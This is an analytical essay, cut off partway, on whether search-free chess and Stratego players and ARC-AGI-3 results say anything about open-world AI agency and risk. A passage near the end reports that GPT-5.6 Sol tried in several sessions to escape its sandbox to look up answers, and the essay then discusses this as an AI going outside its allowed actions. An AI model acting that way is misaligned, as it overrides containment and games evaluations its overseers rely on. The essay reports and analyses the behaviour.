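# Whether game-playing results transfer to open-world AI agency and risk

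## Search-free game players and the claims built on them

A search-free game player is a neural network that picks each move from the current position without first trying out how the game might continue. Most strong chess programs search through enormous numbers of possible move sequences before every move. Examples include Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish, usually considered the strongest chess program (or "engine") today. Several neural networks now play chess at the level of a human master, and perhaps a grandmaster, without searching.

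In arguments about AI risk, some people cite these networks as evidence that an AI could pursue a goal effectively, and dangerously, without anything inside it that looks like explicit planning. Others answer that chess is too unlike the world to show this, or that decades of harmless champion game-playing programs are a reason for calm. Both sides are reasoning from games to open-world tasks, where nobody has fixed all the relevant facts, possible actions and standards of success in advance.

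### One move, with and without search

A single position shows how the parts of a modern chess system differ. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network it studies, from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent. The network's first choice, at 35.8 per cent, was a pawn capture on g7 that gives check but not mate, so a player that follows it misses the immediate win. A queen capture on d7 got 26.1 per cent.

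Those percentages come from a policy network, a neural network that takes a situation as input and gives each possible action a probability or score. It runs once per position and ranks the possible moves, but its output doesn't describe what would happen after any of them.

A value network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. To choose a move with it, the program makes each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This takes one run per legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and requires the rules of chess to work out what each move leads to. Researchers call both methods search-free, although the value method looks one move ahead.

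Search means trying out sequences of future moves in a model of the game before choosing one. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and Leela, which copied its design, combine search with both kinds of network. Each "simulation" starts from the current position and follows moves down a growing tree. It favours moves that have turned out well so far, and seldom-visited moves to which the policy network gave a high probability. When it reaches a new position, it runs the value network there and carries the estimate back up the tree. After a few hundred simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most. In the position above, the search would try the queen capture early on, detect checkmate using the rules of the game, and visit that move more than any other, so the program would play it despite the policy network's mistake.

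Self-play trains a system on games against copies of itself. As *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes it, two copies of a random network first play each other with the help of search. The policy network then learns to predict the search's choices, and the value network learns to predict who won. If 380 of 400 simulations went to the queen capture, the training target for that move would be 95 per cent instead of 28.8. After millions of such corrections, the network without search plays more like the network with search. The improved network makes the next round of search better, and the cycle repeats.

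This technique is called amortised planning. Developers run the computationally heavy search during training, and a network learns to reproduce its results in one pass, so each later move takes little computation. People dispute whether search done during training counts as foresight by the trained network.

All the claims about how well such networks play rest on Elo ratings. An Elo rating predicts the expected score between two players. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player should score on average

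1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points predicts 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 per cent. Only differences enter the formula, so a rating has a meaning only relative to the pool of opponents that produced it. When Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, rated a search-free chess network by its results against a weakened Stockfish, he warned that the resulting number was a calibration against an engine and should not pass for a rating among human players. Much of the argument over search-free chess comes from ignoring warnings of this kind.

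### The 2024 DeepMind study

The best-known search-free player comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The Google DeepMind team wanted to know how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a plain network could learn. They trained the network on Stockfish 16's output, without self-play.

They downloaded 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess site, and extracted about 530 million positions. Stockfish then had 50 milliseconds to assess each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scored pairs of a position and a move. On a single machine the scoring would have taken about 8,864 days. Stockfish reports its judgements in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the team turned a score of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning with the formula

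win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c)).

An advantage of one pawn comes out at 59 per cent. Any forced checkmate, however long, counts as 100.

The network takes a position and one candidate move, both written as short strings of symbols. It predicts which of 128 equal bins, between 0 and 100 per cent, Stockfish's estimate falls into. For the position with the mate on h7, a training example would consist of the board, the move "queen takes h7", and the top bin as the answer. The data include Stockfish's final estimate but not the lines of analysis behind it. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move (separate software lists these) and takes the move with the highest expected score. The result is a policy network in the sense above, with scores in place of probabilities.

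The team trained networks of 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters and entered them in a tournament where each pair of players played 400 games. They also tested all the players on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions with a known winning sequence, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
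| DeepMind network, 9M parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| DeepMind network, 136M | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| DeepMind network, 270M | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
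| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

Memorisation does not explain these results, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles start from a position in the training data, and nearly every new game of chess soon reaches positions that no one has seen before. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based judgement that holds up on unfamiliar boards. Learning this required scale. With only 10,000 training games, the larger networks overfitted, but they outperformed smaller ones when trained on more data.

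The table also shows that a good part of AlphaZero's strength came from search during play. Without search, its policy network was rated 1777, almost 700 points below the full program. Leela's policy network lost 566 points without search. The DeepMind network finished 412 points below its own teacher, a gap at which the weaker side would be expected to score about 9 per cent. Its puzzle score is close to that of AlphaZero with search, but it is clearly weaker over whole games.

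The DeepMind player needed two patches, both relevant to the claim that it was "search-free". The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The program therefore checked for this separately and scored any such move at 50 per cent. The second patch helped the player finish games it was winning. In a game against a human, the smallest network had one move that forced mate in three and another that forced mate in five. Both fell into the top scoring bin, and it chose the slower one. It might have kept switching between winning lines on later turns until it let the win slip. To prevent this, when the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. The player was therefore search-free except when Stockfish,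 a search engine, helped it finish games that were already won.

### The dispute over the rating

The table omits the rating that made the study famous. The 270-million-parameter network earned a blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games on Lichess when it accepted only human challengers. (In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game.) Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was 2299.

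On a single scale, a player rated 2895 would be expected to take 97 per cent of the points from one rated 2299, yet both ratings belong to the same network. Ruoss and colleagues offered three explanations. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes profit from the indecision just described. Humans and programs rarely meet on Lichess, so their ratings may have drifted apart. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people.

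*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether the bot's human opponents were representative. Lichess does not pair people with bots automatically, so a human has to find the bot and challenge it, and nobody knows how the people who do that compare with ordinary players. The critic also questioned how the bot's Lichess rating converts to a rating from FIDE, the international federation, which requires 2500 for the grandmaster title. The critic guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above FIDE ratings, perhaps more at the top, so a Lichess rating of 2900 might only just reach grandmaster strength.

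The researchers replied in the comments that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans of all levels. The critic accepted this and amended the post. Another commenter, a regular on the site, thought the original doubt was misplaced because most grandmasters there have blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800. These reports are informal, and the 6–0 result is not in the paper, but they make it hard to maintain that the rating came from beating weak players.

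The objection about time is harder to answer. A human can calculate much further in two hours than in three minutes, while a network that chooses its move in one pass gains nothing from a longer clock. Blitz therefore makes the network look stronger relative to humans than a longer game would. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, decline to call any search-free network a "grandmaster", partly because none has played at classical time controls, where such a claim would have to be settled. Apart from online blitz, they found only one reported record against a human, Lin and colleagues' 5–0 result with Leela's network against one player rated slightly above 2100.

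So the evidence supports little more than "strong master, and probably a grandmaster at blitz." The exact title hardly matters to whether skill without search is possible at all, but it matters a good deal to the claim that a search-free network can do whatever a planner can. The 412-point gap between the network and its teacher is better evidence on that claim than either Lichess rating.

### Stronger search-free players since 2024

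DeepMind's network was arguably not the strongest of its kind even when it appeared. According to the LessWrong critique, the first version of the paper left out Leela's newer networks. Within weeks, the Leela Chess Zero team published its own comparison, *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). On hard Lichess puzzles, rated between 2200 and 2800, its latest networks did better than DeepMind's largest. The newest, BT4, did so even with its policy network alone, although the team estimates that choosing moves by value generally adds about 150 Elo points on such tests. The gain came with a switch to transformers, in which each square of the board can draw directly on any other. In Leela's older networks, each square exchanged information only with its neighbours in each layer, and according to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), those networks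 struggled to connect pieces on opposite sides of the board.

Monroe and colleagues then put the two families into one tournament, with 200 games between each pair and DeepMind's network fixed at a rating of 2299. Leela's 191-million-parameter network reached 2374 when it played its top policy move and 2466 when it chose moves by value. The policy version used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move as DeepMind's network. Leela's network was trained on games that an earlier Leela network played against itself with 600 steps of search per move, so the training data was again produced with search.

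Miłosz and colleagues started from this same network and asked whether imitating a search is the right way to train a player that won't be able to search. In their view, the search's choices are only a rough guide to the best move for such a player. The training games also came from play with search, so they contain few of the awkward positions that a weaker, search-free player gets into. They therefore trained the network further through self-play with no search on either side, and penalised it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about two thousand training steps, the best version was 16.6 Elo points above the original, with a margin of error of 8.3, and scored 52 per cent against it over 1,000 games. They call the edge slender and note that picking the best of many versions inflates it.

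Their side results are more informative than the 16.6 points. In one, a control network they trained only on puzzles solved 96.8 per cent of a large puzzle set, against 93.9 for the original, but was about 258 Elo points weaker in actual play. Puzzle accuracy, which much of this literature uses as a stand-in for playing strength, can evidently rise while strength falls sharply.

The original network also becomes less reliable as the mate gets further away. It finds a mate in one 99.9 per cent of the time, so the missed queen capture on h7 is a rare accident, but the rate falls to 98.8 per cent for a mate in two, 92.6 for three, 77.2 for four and 58.0 for five. An engine with search can work these lines out, whereas the network has to recognise them. In 71 per cent of its puzzle failures the right move was its second choice, as the queen capture was. The decline with depth does not prove that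 the network merely matches patterns, since Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence of learned look-ahead inside Leela's networks.

Other designs are hard to classify as searching or search-free. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents DiffuSearch, a chess network, and credits it with long-term planning even though no outside search procedure guides it. Badanin's survey of the field lists Queen, a 2026 system that combines a chess network with a language model, explains its moves and reaches 2697 Elo. That rating comes from a separate evaluation and cannot be compared with Leela's 2466.

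Badanin's survey, from October 2026, describes Stockfish and the full versions of Leela and AlphaZero as far stronger than any model without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes an April 2026 rating list that puts Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, again in a separate rating pool. Search adds a lot to Leela's transformer network, which plays like a strong master on its own but has beaten Stockfish in computer tournaments as part of the full Leela program.

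### What might transfer from games

People may mean any of four things when they say that such results do or do not "transfer" to the wider world, and evidence about one settles little about the others.

Hardly anyone expects the trained chess network itself to do anything other than chess, and even small changes to the game can badly weaken its play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that DeepMind's network drops to near amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start.

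AlphaZero's training method has a better record of transfer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced the program, applied a single algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, supplying only the rules of each game. But each game needed its own training run. All three games also have exact rules, and a computer can play as many practice games as its owners can pay for. Programs trained this way have characteristic failures too.

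DeepMind's chess network plays well without search, which refutes the claim that strong play at a planning game always requires planning during play. Ruoss and colleagues concluded more broadly that transformers can absorb sophisticated algorithms and that their skill amounts to more than statistical pattern recognition. Someone can accept that conclusion and still think the network useless outside chess. Training it required 15 billion evaluations from a chess engine that already played better than the network ever would. Ruoss and colleagues thought a network trained this way was unlikely to play much better than the engine it learned from.

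Claims about danger concern what a capable system would do to people, which chess ratings do not measure. Ruoss and colleagues expected large transformers to have significant consequences for society, but wrote that such concerns do not apply to closed domains like chess. Any lesson about danger therefore needs premises from outside the games about what AI systems aim at and what they can affect.

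### Two opposed inferences

Pessimists, who think loss of control over advanced AI is likely by default, reason roughly as follows. Chess used to be the standard example of a task that requires thinking ahead. Networks now play it better than almost any human while reacting to one position at a time. A system can therefore pursue a goal effectively without a component that lays out plans and compares them, and a future AI could outmanoeuvre people without one. If so, building an AI with no planner, or looking inside an AI and finding none, would offer little reassurance.

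Optimists, who think that loss of control is unlikely or that ordinary means can avoid it, also point to game-playing programs. Chess programs have played better than any human for decades without any sign of behaviour aimed beyond the board, and optimists expect that more general systems can likewise be very good at their tasks without pursuing anything else. Some make the more modest claim that search-free chess is not evidence about dangerous AI, because a game has known rules, a fully visible board, a fixed objective (what a system is trained or told to achieve, such as winning the game) and unlimited practice, and the world has none of these.

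## Known rules and a fully visible board

Chess hides almost nothing from its players, and its rules are the same in practice games as in real ones. Sceptics about search-free chess usually name these two features first. The features matter in different ways, and a standard piece of mathematics distinguishes them.

### Why the present position can be enough

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task in which an agent makes a series of decisions. It consists of a set of states s, the actions a available in each state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Chess has two players, but it fits this description if we fix the opponent and treat their reply as part of the result of a move. The reward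 is zero until the game ends, then 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

Write Q*(s, a) for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In chess this is simply the expected score. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. (Tasks that never end also need a factor that shrinks distant rewards.) The best policy is then

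π*(s) = argmax Q*(s, a),

meaning the action a that makes Q*(s, a) largest.

That formula does not include the history of the game. If two games reach the same state by different routes, the same actions are available from then on, with the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each next state. The same strategy is therefore best in both games, and a player doesn't need to remember the route to follow it.

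This explains much of the search-free chess results. Every position has a fixed correct score for each move, and the 2024 DeepMind team trained its network on Stockfish's estimates of something very close to those scores. If the queen can capture on h7 with mate, that move scores 1 however the pieces got there. A network that reproduced Q* exactly would play perfect chess without search. The mathematics guarantees that this function exists, but not that a network of practical size can represent it. Accuracy falls from mates in one to mates in five, which suggests that current networks only approximate it.

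P encodes the known rules. If bishops moved differently, Q* would change, and scores learned under the old rules would be wrong. The chess network did not have to learn which rules applied, because its designers had fixed them before training began.

### When the same view calls for different actions

Many tasks are partially observable. The agent receives only an observation o, which the state s produces with probability O(o | s), and several states can produce the same observation.

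Suppose a delivery robot learns at the front desk whether a parcel is for the left or the right office, each equally likely, then rides a lift to a corridor that looks the same every time. A correct delivery earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A robot that decides from the camera image alone turns left with some fixed probability p, so its expected reward is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for any p. A robot that remembers "left" or "right" from the desk earns 1. More training on corridor images would not help the first robot, because the images don't show which office is correct.

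Now suppose the clerk at the desk is right only 90 per cent of the time. The robot then needs a belief b, which assigns each hidden state a probability given everything the robot has observed and done so far. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

with the sum over the old states s. (The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.) Suppose too that the robot can phone the recipient, which settles the matter but costs 0.2. After hearing from the clerk, going straight to the named office earns 0.9 on average and phoning first earns 0.8, so it should go. If the desk was unattended, guessing earns 0.5 and phoning still earns 0.8, so it should phone. The corridor looks identical in both cases. The right actions differ, and one of them has no purpose except to get information.

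A belief contains everything in the history that bears on the future, so it can replace the state, and the best policy is again an argmax over actions, now of Q*(b, a). An agent therefore needs memory when facts are hidden, but hidden facts alone don't make search necessary, because a network given the history, or a good enough summary of it, could still choose its action in one pass.

The draw by repetition is a small case of this in chess. Suppose White is a rook ahead and can give a check that drives the black king back to a square it has already visited. The check is harmless the first time, but it turns a winning position into a draw when it would bring about the position's third occurrence. The DeepMind network takes only the board as input, so it scores the check the same both times. Strictly speaking, the state in chess includes the record of earlier positions, and the board is only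 an observation of that state. DeepMind's patch kept the record outside the network, so it catches the draw only when it is one move away, and the network still can't avoid it earlier. AlphaZero had already addressed the problem by including the last eight positions and a count of repetitions in its network's input.

### Stratego without search

In 2022 DeepMind tried search-free play in Stratego, a game with dozens of hidden pieces, where the method should fail if it depends on a visible board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces with their ranks facing away from the opponent, then tries to capture the other side's flag. The opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. The two players' opening arrangements can combine in roughly 10^66 ways.

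Hidden pieces require memory, and against an opponent who adapts, they also mean there may be no single best action. An opponent would soon learn to attack a flag that was always in the same corner, so good play has to be partly random. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Plain self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies in such games, as two people playing rock-paper-scissors would if each kept switching to whatever beat the other's last habit.

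Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, damped the cycling by penalising each copy of their program, DeepNash, for deviating from a reference strategy. Once self-play settled on a strategy under that penalty, they made it the new reference and repeated the process. In theory, this converges on an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

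DeepNash does not search during play. Its network assigns a probability to each move, and the program discards the very unlikely moves and chooses randomly among the rest according to their probabilities. It beat earlier Stratego programs in about 97 per cent of games. It won 84 per cent of 50 ranked games against expert humans on the Gravon website, which placed it in the site's all-time top three. It also bluffed. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece, an 8, with a weak scout that the human had not identified. The human mistook the scout for the most powerful piece, sent a spy to ambush it, and lost the spy.

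DeepNash reached expert level without a fully visible board, so visibility isn't the decisive difference, at least for skill at that level. The hidden pieces made memory necessary, and its designers supplied it by including a summary of the past in the network's input. This summary included the last 40 moves and the ranks that each enemy piece could still have, given what had happened so far. The network then chose each move from that input in one pass.

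Search would still have helped in Stratego, as it does in chess. Sokota and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, judge that earlier programs fell short of the best human players. Their own program, which searches during play, far surpassed those players.

### Hidden facts, unknown rules and open lists of actions

The only thing hidden from DeepNash was how its opponent had arranged 40 known pieces, and its designers could in principle have listed every possible arrangement. The rules fixed what each piece could do and what counted as winning, and DeepNash had played an enormous number of practice games under those same rules.

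An unknown rule is harder to deal with than a hidden fact because, in practice, nobody gives the agent a list of possible rulebooks. If the agent had that list and a probability for each rulebook, it could treat the pair (s, θ) as the state, where θ is the rulebook. The belief formula would then apply unchanged, and the agent would learn the rules by watching what its actions do. Without the list, the agent has to think up possible rules before it can weigh them, as a person does with an unfamiliar machine.

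The agent also can't have the answers stored. The chess network trained on only one Q*. New rules mean a new Q*, and the agent's only evidence about it is what it has observed since entering the game. A reactive policy would have to use those observations to choose a good action in one pass, having learned how to do so from other games.

Some tasks also lack a list of actions. Computing argmax Q*(s, a) requires a set of actions a to compare, and in chess the rules provide it. Much of a manager's skill in handling a late shipment is in coming up with the options, which might include phoning the carrier, buying the goods elsewhere, renegotiating the deadline or doing something that nobody in the firm has thought of before.

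Stratego hides the identities of the opponent's pieces but keeps the other conditions, including known rules. The best test of play when the rules are also unknown is a set of games published in March 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, builds puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's first interactive set, 135 small video games. On each turn, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. Each game allows some subset of five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are, or what it takes to finish a level.

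The designers tried to prevent players from relying on outside knowledge. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. To check that each game was new, the team counted two games as too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also tested the levels with random moves, and their threshold for accepting a level was that such moves solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

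Twenty-five of the games are public and deliberately easier than the rest. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models through the companies' own interfaces, and the last 55 are for a prize competition. The foundation does not consider scores on the public games a measure of progress. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human games.

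Scoring compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number people took. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI needs a, the level scores

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Thinking and calculating between moves do not lower the score. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

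The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two finished it on first sight. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

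### From half a per cent to a full score

At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games (0.51 in some later accounts). Finishing only the tutorial level of every game at human speed would earn 6.7 per cent on five-level games, so the March models were failing almost immediately. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 per cent, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, the benchmark was nearly saturated, provided the model could retain its own reasoning.

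| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from the results the foundation released on the 4th, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises. The company Tufa Labs won the prize competition with 72.56 per cent. Winning entries are open source and run offline. The competition's $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

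The two columns differ in the harness, the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. In July, OpenAI investigated why Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at puzzles that most people can at least begin. It found that the standard harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work the game out again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. One retains the reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces an overlong record with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

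Like the delivery robot, the player has to infer a hidden fact. Here that fact is the rules of the game, and the only evidence is the history of moves and their effects. If a harness deletes the player's conclusions, the player is in the same position as the robot in the corridor with no memory of the desk. The score under the standard harness therefore measures both how well the player learns a game and how well it chooses what to write down before its conclusions are next deleted.

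ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on the setting. With its reasoning state preserved, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting, including 96.7 per cent with effort set to "none". Extra thinking on each turn was apparently making up for memory lost in the standard harness.

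The foundation defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a truly general AI ought to be able to manage its own notes. In March it also had evidence that a harness can contain hidden human help. On one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent inside a harness from Duke University, while on another it scored 0 per cent both with and without the harness. Researchers had built such harnesses with a few of the games in mind, and the benefit did not carry over to others. That objection applies only weakly to retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no hints about these games and which OpenAI's customers use for ordinary work. The right-hand column is more relevant to what deployed agents can do in an unfamiliar setting.

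The foundation had thought that speed of learning was the gap between people and AI most likely to last. It expected even an AI that finished the games to need far more trial and error than people. But with its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

### Explicit models of each game

People can read some of how these systems played, and it looks quite unlike a chess network ranking moves. Under the standard harness, Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a game of extending and rotating arms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the number after each verb is a colour and the other is a length. The notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next. They therefore contained both a plan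 and a world model, which this report defines as a representation that predicts how an action changes a situation.

Astra did more when it could run code. In a maze with guards, ARC Prize watched it write a program to find routes, then add programs for combat and moving patrols, and use a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, requires this routine. The model first decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's mechanism as a program, tests that program against the recorded history, and uses it to plan before acting. Schema scored about 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rules allowed a second run with a stronger model or setting on any game that scored below 80, and the better result counted.

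NVIDIA's AVO, running Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the public games, for a score of 100 per cent. AVO is a general coding agent with a lasting memory, a set of tools and a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA (2026) first used it to speed up software for its processors. It explored more than 500 ideas and produced a program up to 10.5 per cent faster than a leading hand-tuned one. For the games, the team changed only the task-specific tools and the scoring. NVIDIA compares the 100 per cent with a "30% model baseline", but that baseline matches Opus 5's official score on the harder semi-private games, so the comparison overstates what AVO added.

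Schema's designers told their models to write simulators, which leaves open whether the models needed them. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a looser experiment in which the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened, but no advice on method. Opus 5 scored 96.2 per cent on the public games and wrote 269 programs. It wrote parsers, which turn the coloured grid into a list of objects, for all 25 games and search functions for 23, but simulators that could run the game for only nine.

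*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of one agent in a controlled test on the public games. The first kept a verbal description of the game. The second also had to maintain a working program of it. The third had to simplify that program periodically as well, and the fourth had the further task of checking that the program reproduced every past observation exactly. With GPT-5.5, the version with only a verbal description outperformed the one that added only a program. The version with checking performed best in every condition, though sometimes only slightly, and used far more resources. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a verbal description finished every public level, in 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline.

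A strong enough model therefore doesn't need a runnable simulator, but these experiments don't show that an agent can do without a world model. Rodionov's simplest agent still had instructions to keep a textual model of the game and could run small programs at any time. None of the experiments removed the world model entirely. Astra's 99.9 per cent doesn't settle the question either, because outsiders cannot read the reasoning state that made the difference.

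Systems with a poor model of the game, or none, have done badly, which suggests that they need a good one. In a 2025 trial competition on three hidden games, the winning network learned which actions were likely to change the picture and used that to explore. It scored 12.58 per cent. The runner-up, which built a map of the screens it had visited, scored 6.71 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation describes both methods as informed trial and error. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists three common faults in the language models of spring 2026. In the first, "True Local Effect, False World Model", the language model correctly noticed what an action had just done but drew the wrong general rule from it. The other two were mistaking the game for one it knew from training, and finishing a level without learning anything it could use on the next.

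A network might still be able to play unfamiliar games reactively. The belief formula allows it, and a network trained on enough varied games might learn to go straight from history to action. But the systems that have mastered games with unknown rules worked the rules out during play, and the ones whose work can be read wrote the rules down and planned with them. Search-free chess is therefore weak evidence that an AI could do well in unfamiliar surroundings without planning, because the chess network had already learned the game in training and met no unfamiliar rules during play.

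The same results weaken the counterargument that game-playing skill must fail once the rules are unknown. In March 2026 a benchmark supported that counterargument, with every leading model scoring below 1 per cent. By September a model was learning games with unknown rules with less trial and error than most people need.

### What ARC-AGI-3 still shares with ordinary games

ARC Prize warns against reading too much into the full score. Its games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so one clean observation can be enough to establish a rule. In a business or a laboratory, the same action may work one day and fail the next for reasons nobody recorded. Chance alone is not much of an obstacle, though. OpenAI points out that Sol, working through its coding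 tool, beat a randomised challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after Sol's training data ends, but its rules are printed on the cards.

The goal is unstated, but the player has ways to recognize it. The foundation tells the model in its standard prompt that it is playing a game and should win, and the software reports which level it has reached. A player who reaches the right configuration by chance finds out immediately. The designers also guarantee that a solution exists, that a member of the public can find it in about 20 minutes, and that an easy first level will introduce the main idea. Few tasks in measures of paid work or research come with such guarantees.

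Mistakes are also easy to recover from. Many games have an undo button, and a player can restart a level by using some extra actions. The grid stays still while the player thinks, even for hours. Most of the relevant facts are on the screen, although the games can keep some hidden state, such as a count of remaining lives.

ARC-AGI-3 resembles chess most closely in having a complete list of actions. The player has five keys, an undo and a click, and the only unknown about these actions is what each one does. A harness that includes a computer makes many more actions possible. When Berman reran his set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model scored 73.7 per cent and needed about three times as many moves as Opus 5. In 7 of its 25 sessions, it also tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in, to look for answers on the internet. Opus 5 never did this, and ARC Prize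 saw no sign of it from Astra in a similar set-up. No designer had listed Sol's attempts as possible actions, though they failed because the sandbox had no internet connection.

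## Fixed objectives

GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get out of its sandbox to look for answers that would have raised its score, though this wasn't a move in any of the games it was playing. A chess engine has no such option because it can win only by playing chess.

People who say that games have fixed objectives usually mean that the objectives are both exact and confined. The objective of chess is exact because the rules define winning and leave no room for judgement. ARC-AGI-3 gives players no stated goal, but each level still has an exact winning condition. The objective of chess is also confined because it ranks only board positions and legal moves, so nothing outside the board can serve it. A task can have one of these properties without the other, and losing exactness has quite different consequences from losing confinement.

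### Winning a game and raising a profit

In a Markov decision process, exactness concerns the values of the reward R(s, a), which should be highest for the outcomes people really want. Confinement concerns which states s and actions a the reward covers. In chess, s is always a position and a is always a legal move. A program that computed argmax Q*(s, a) without error would still return a legal move, because it compares only legal moves. Unplugging the opponent's computer isn't one of them, so it has no score rather than a low one.

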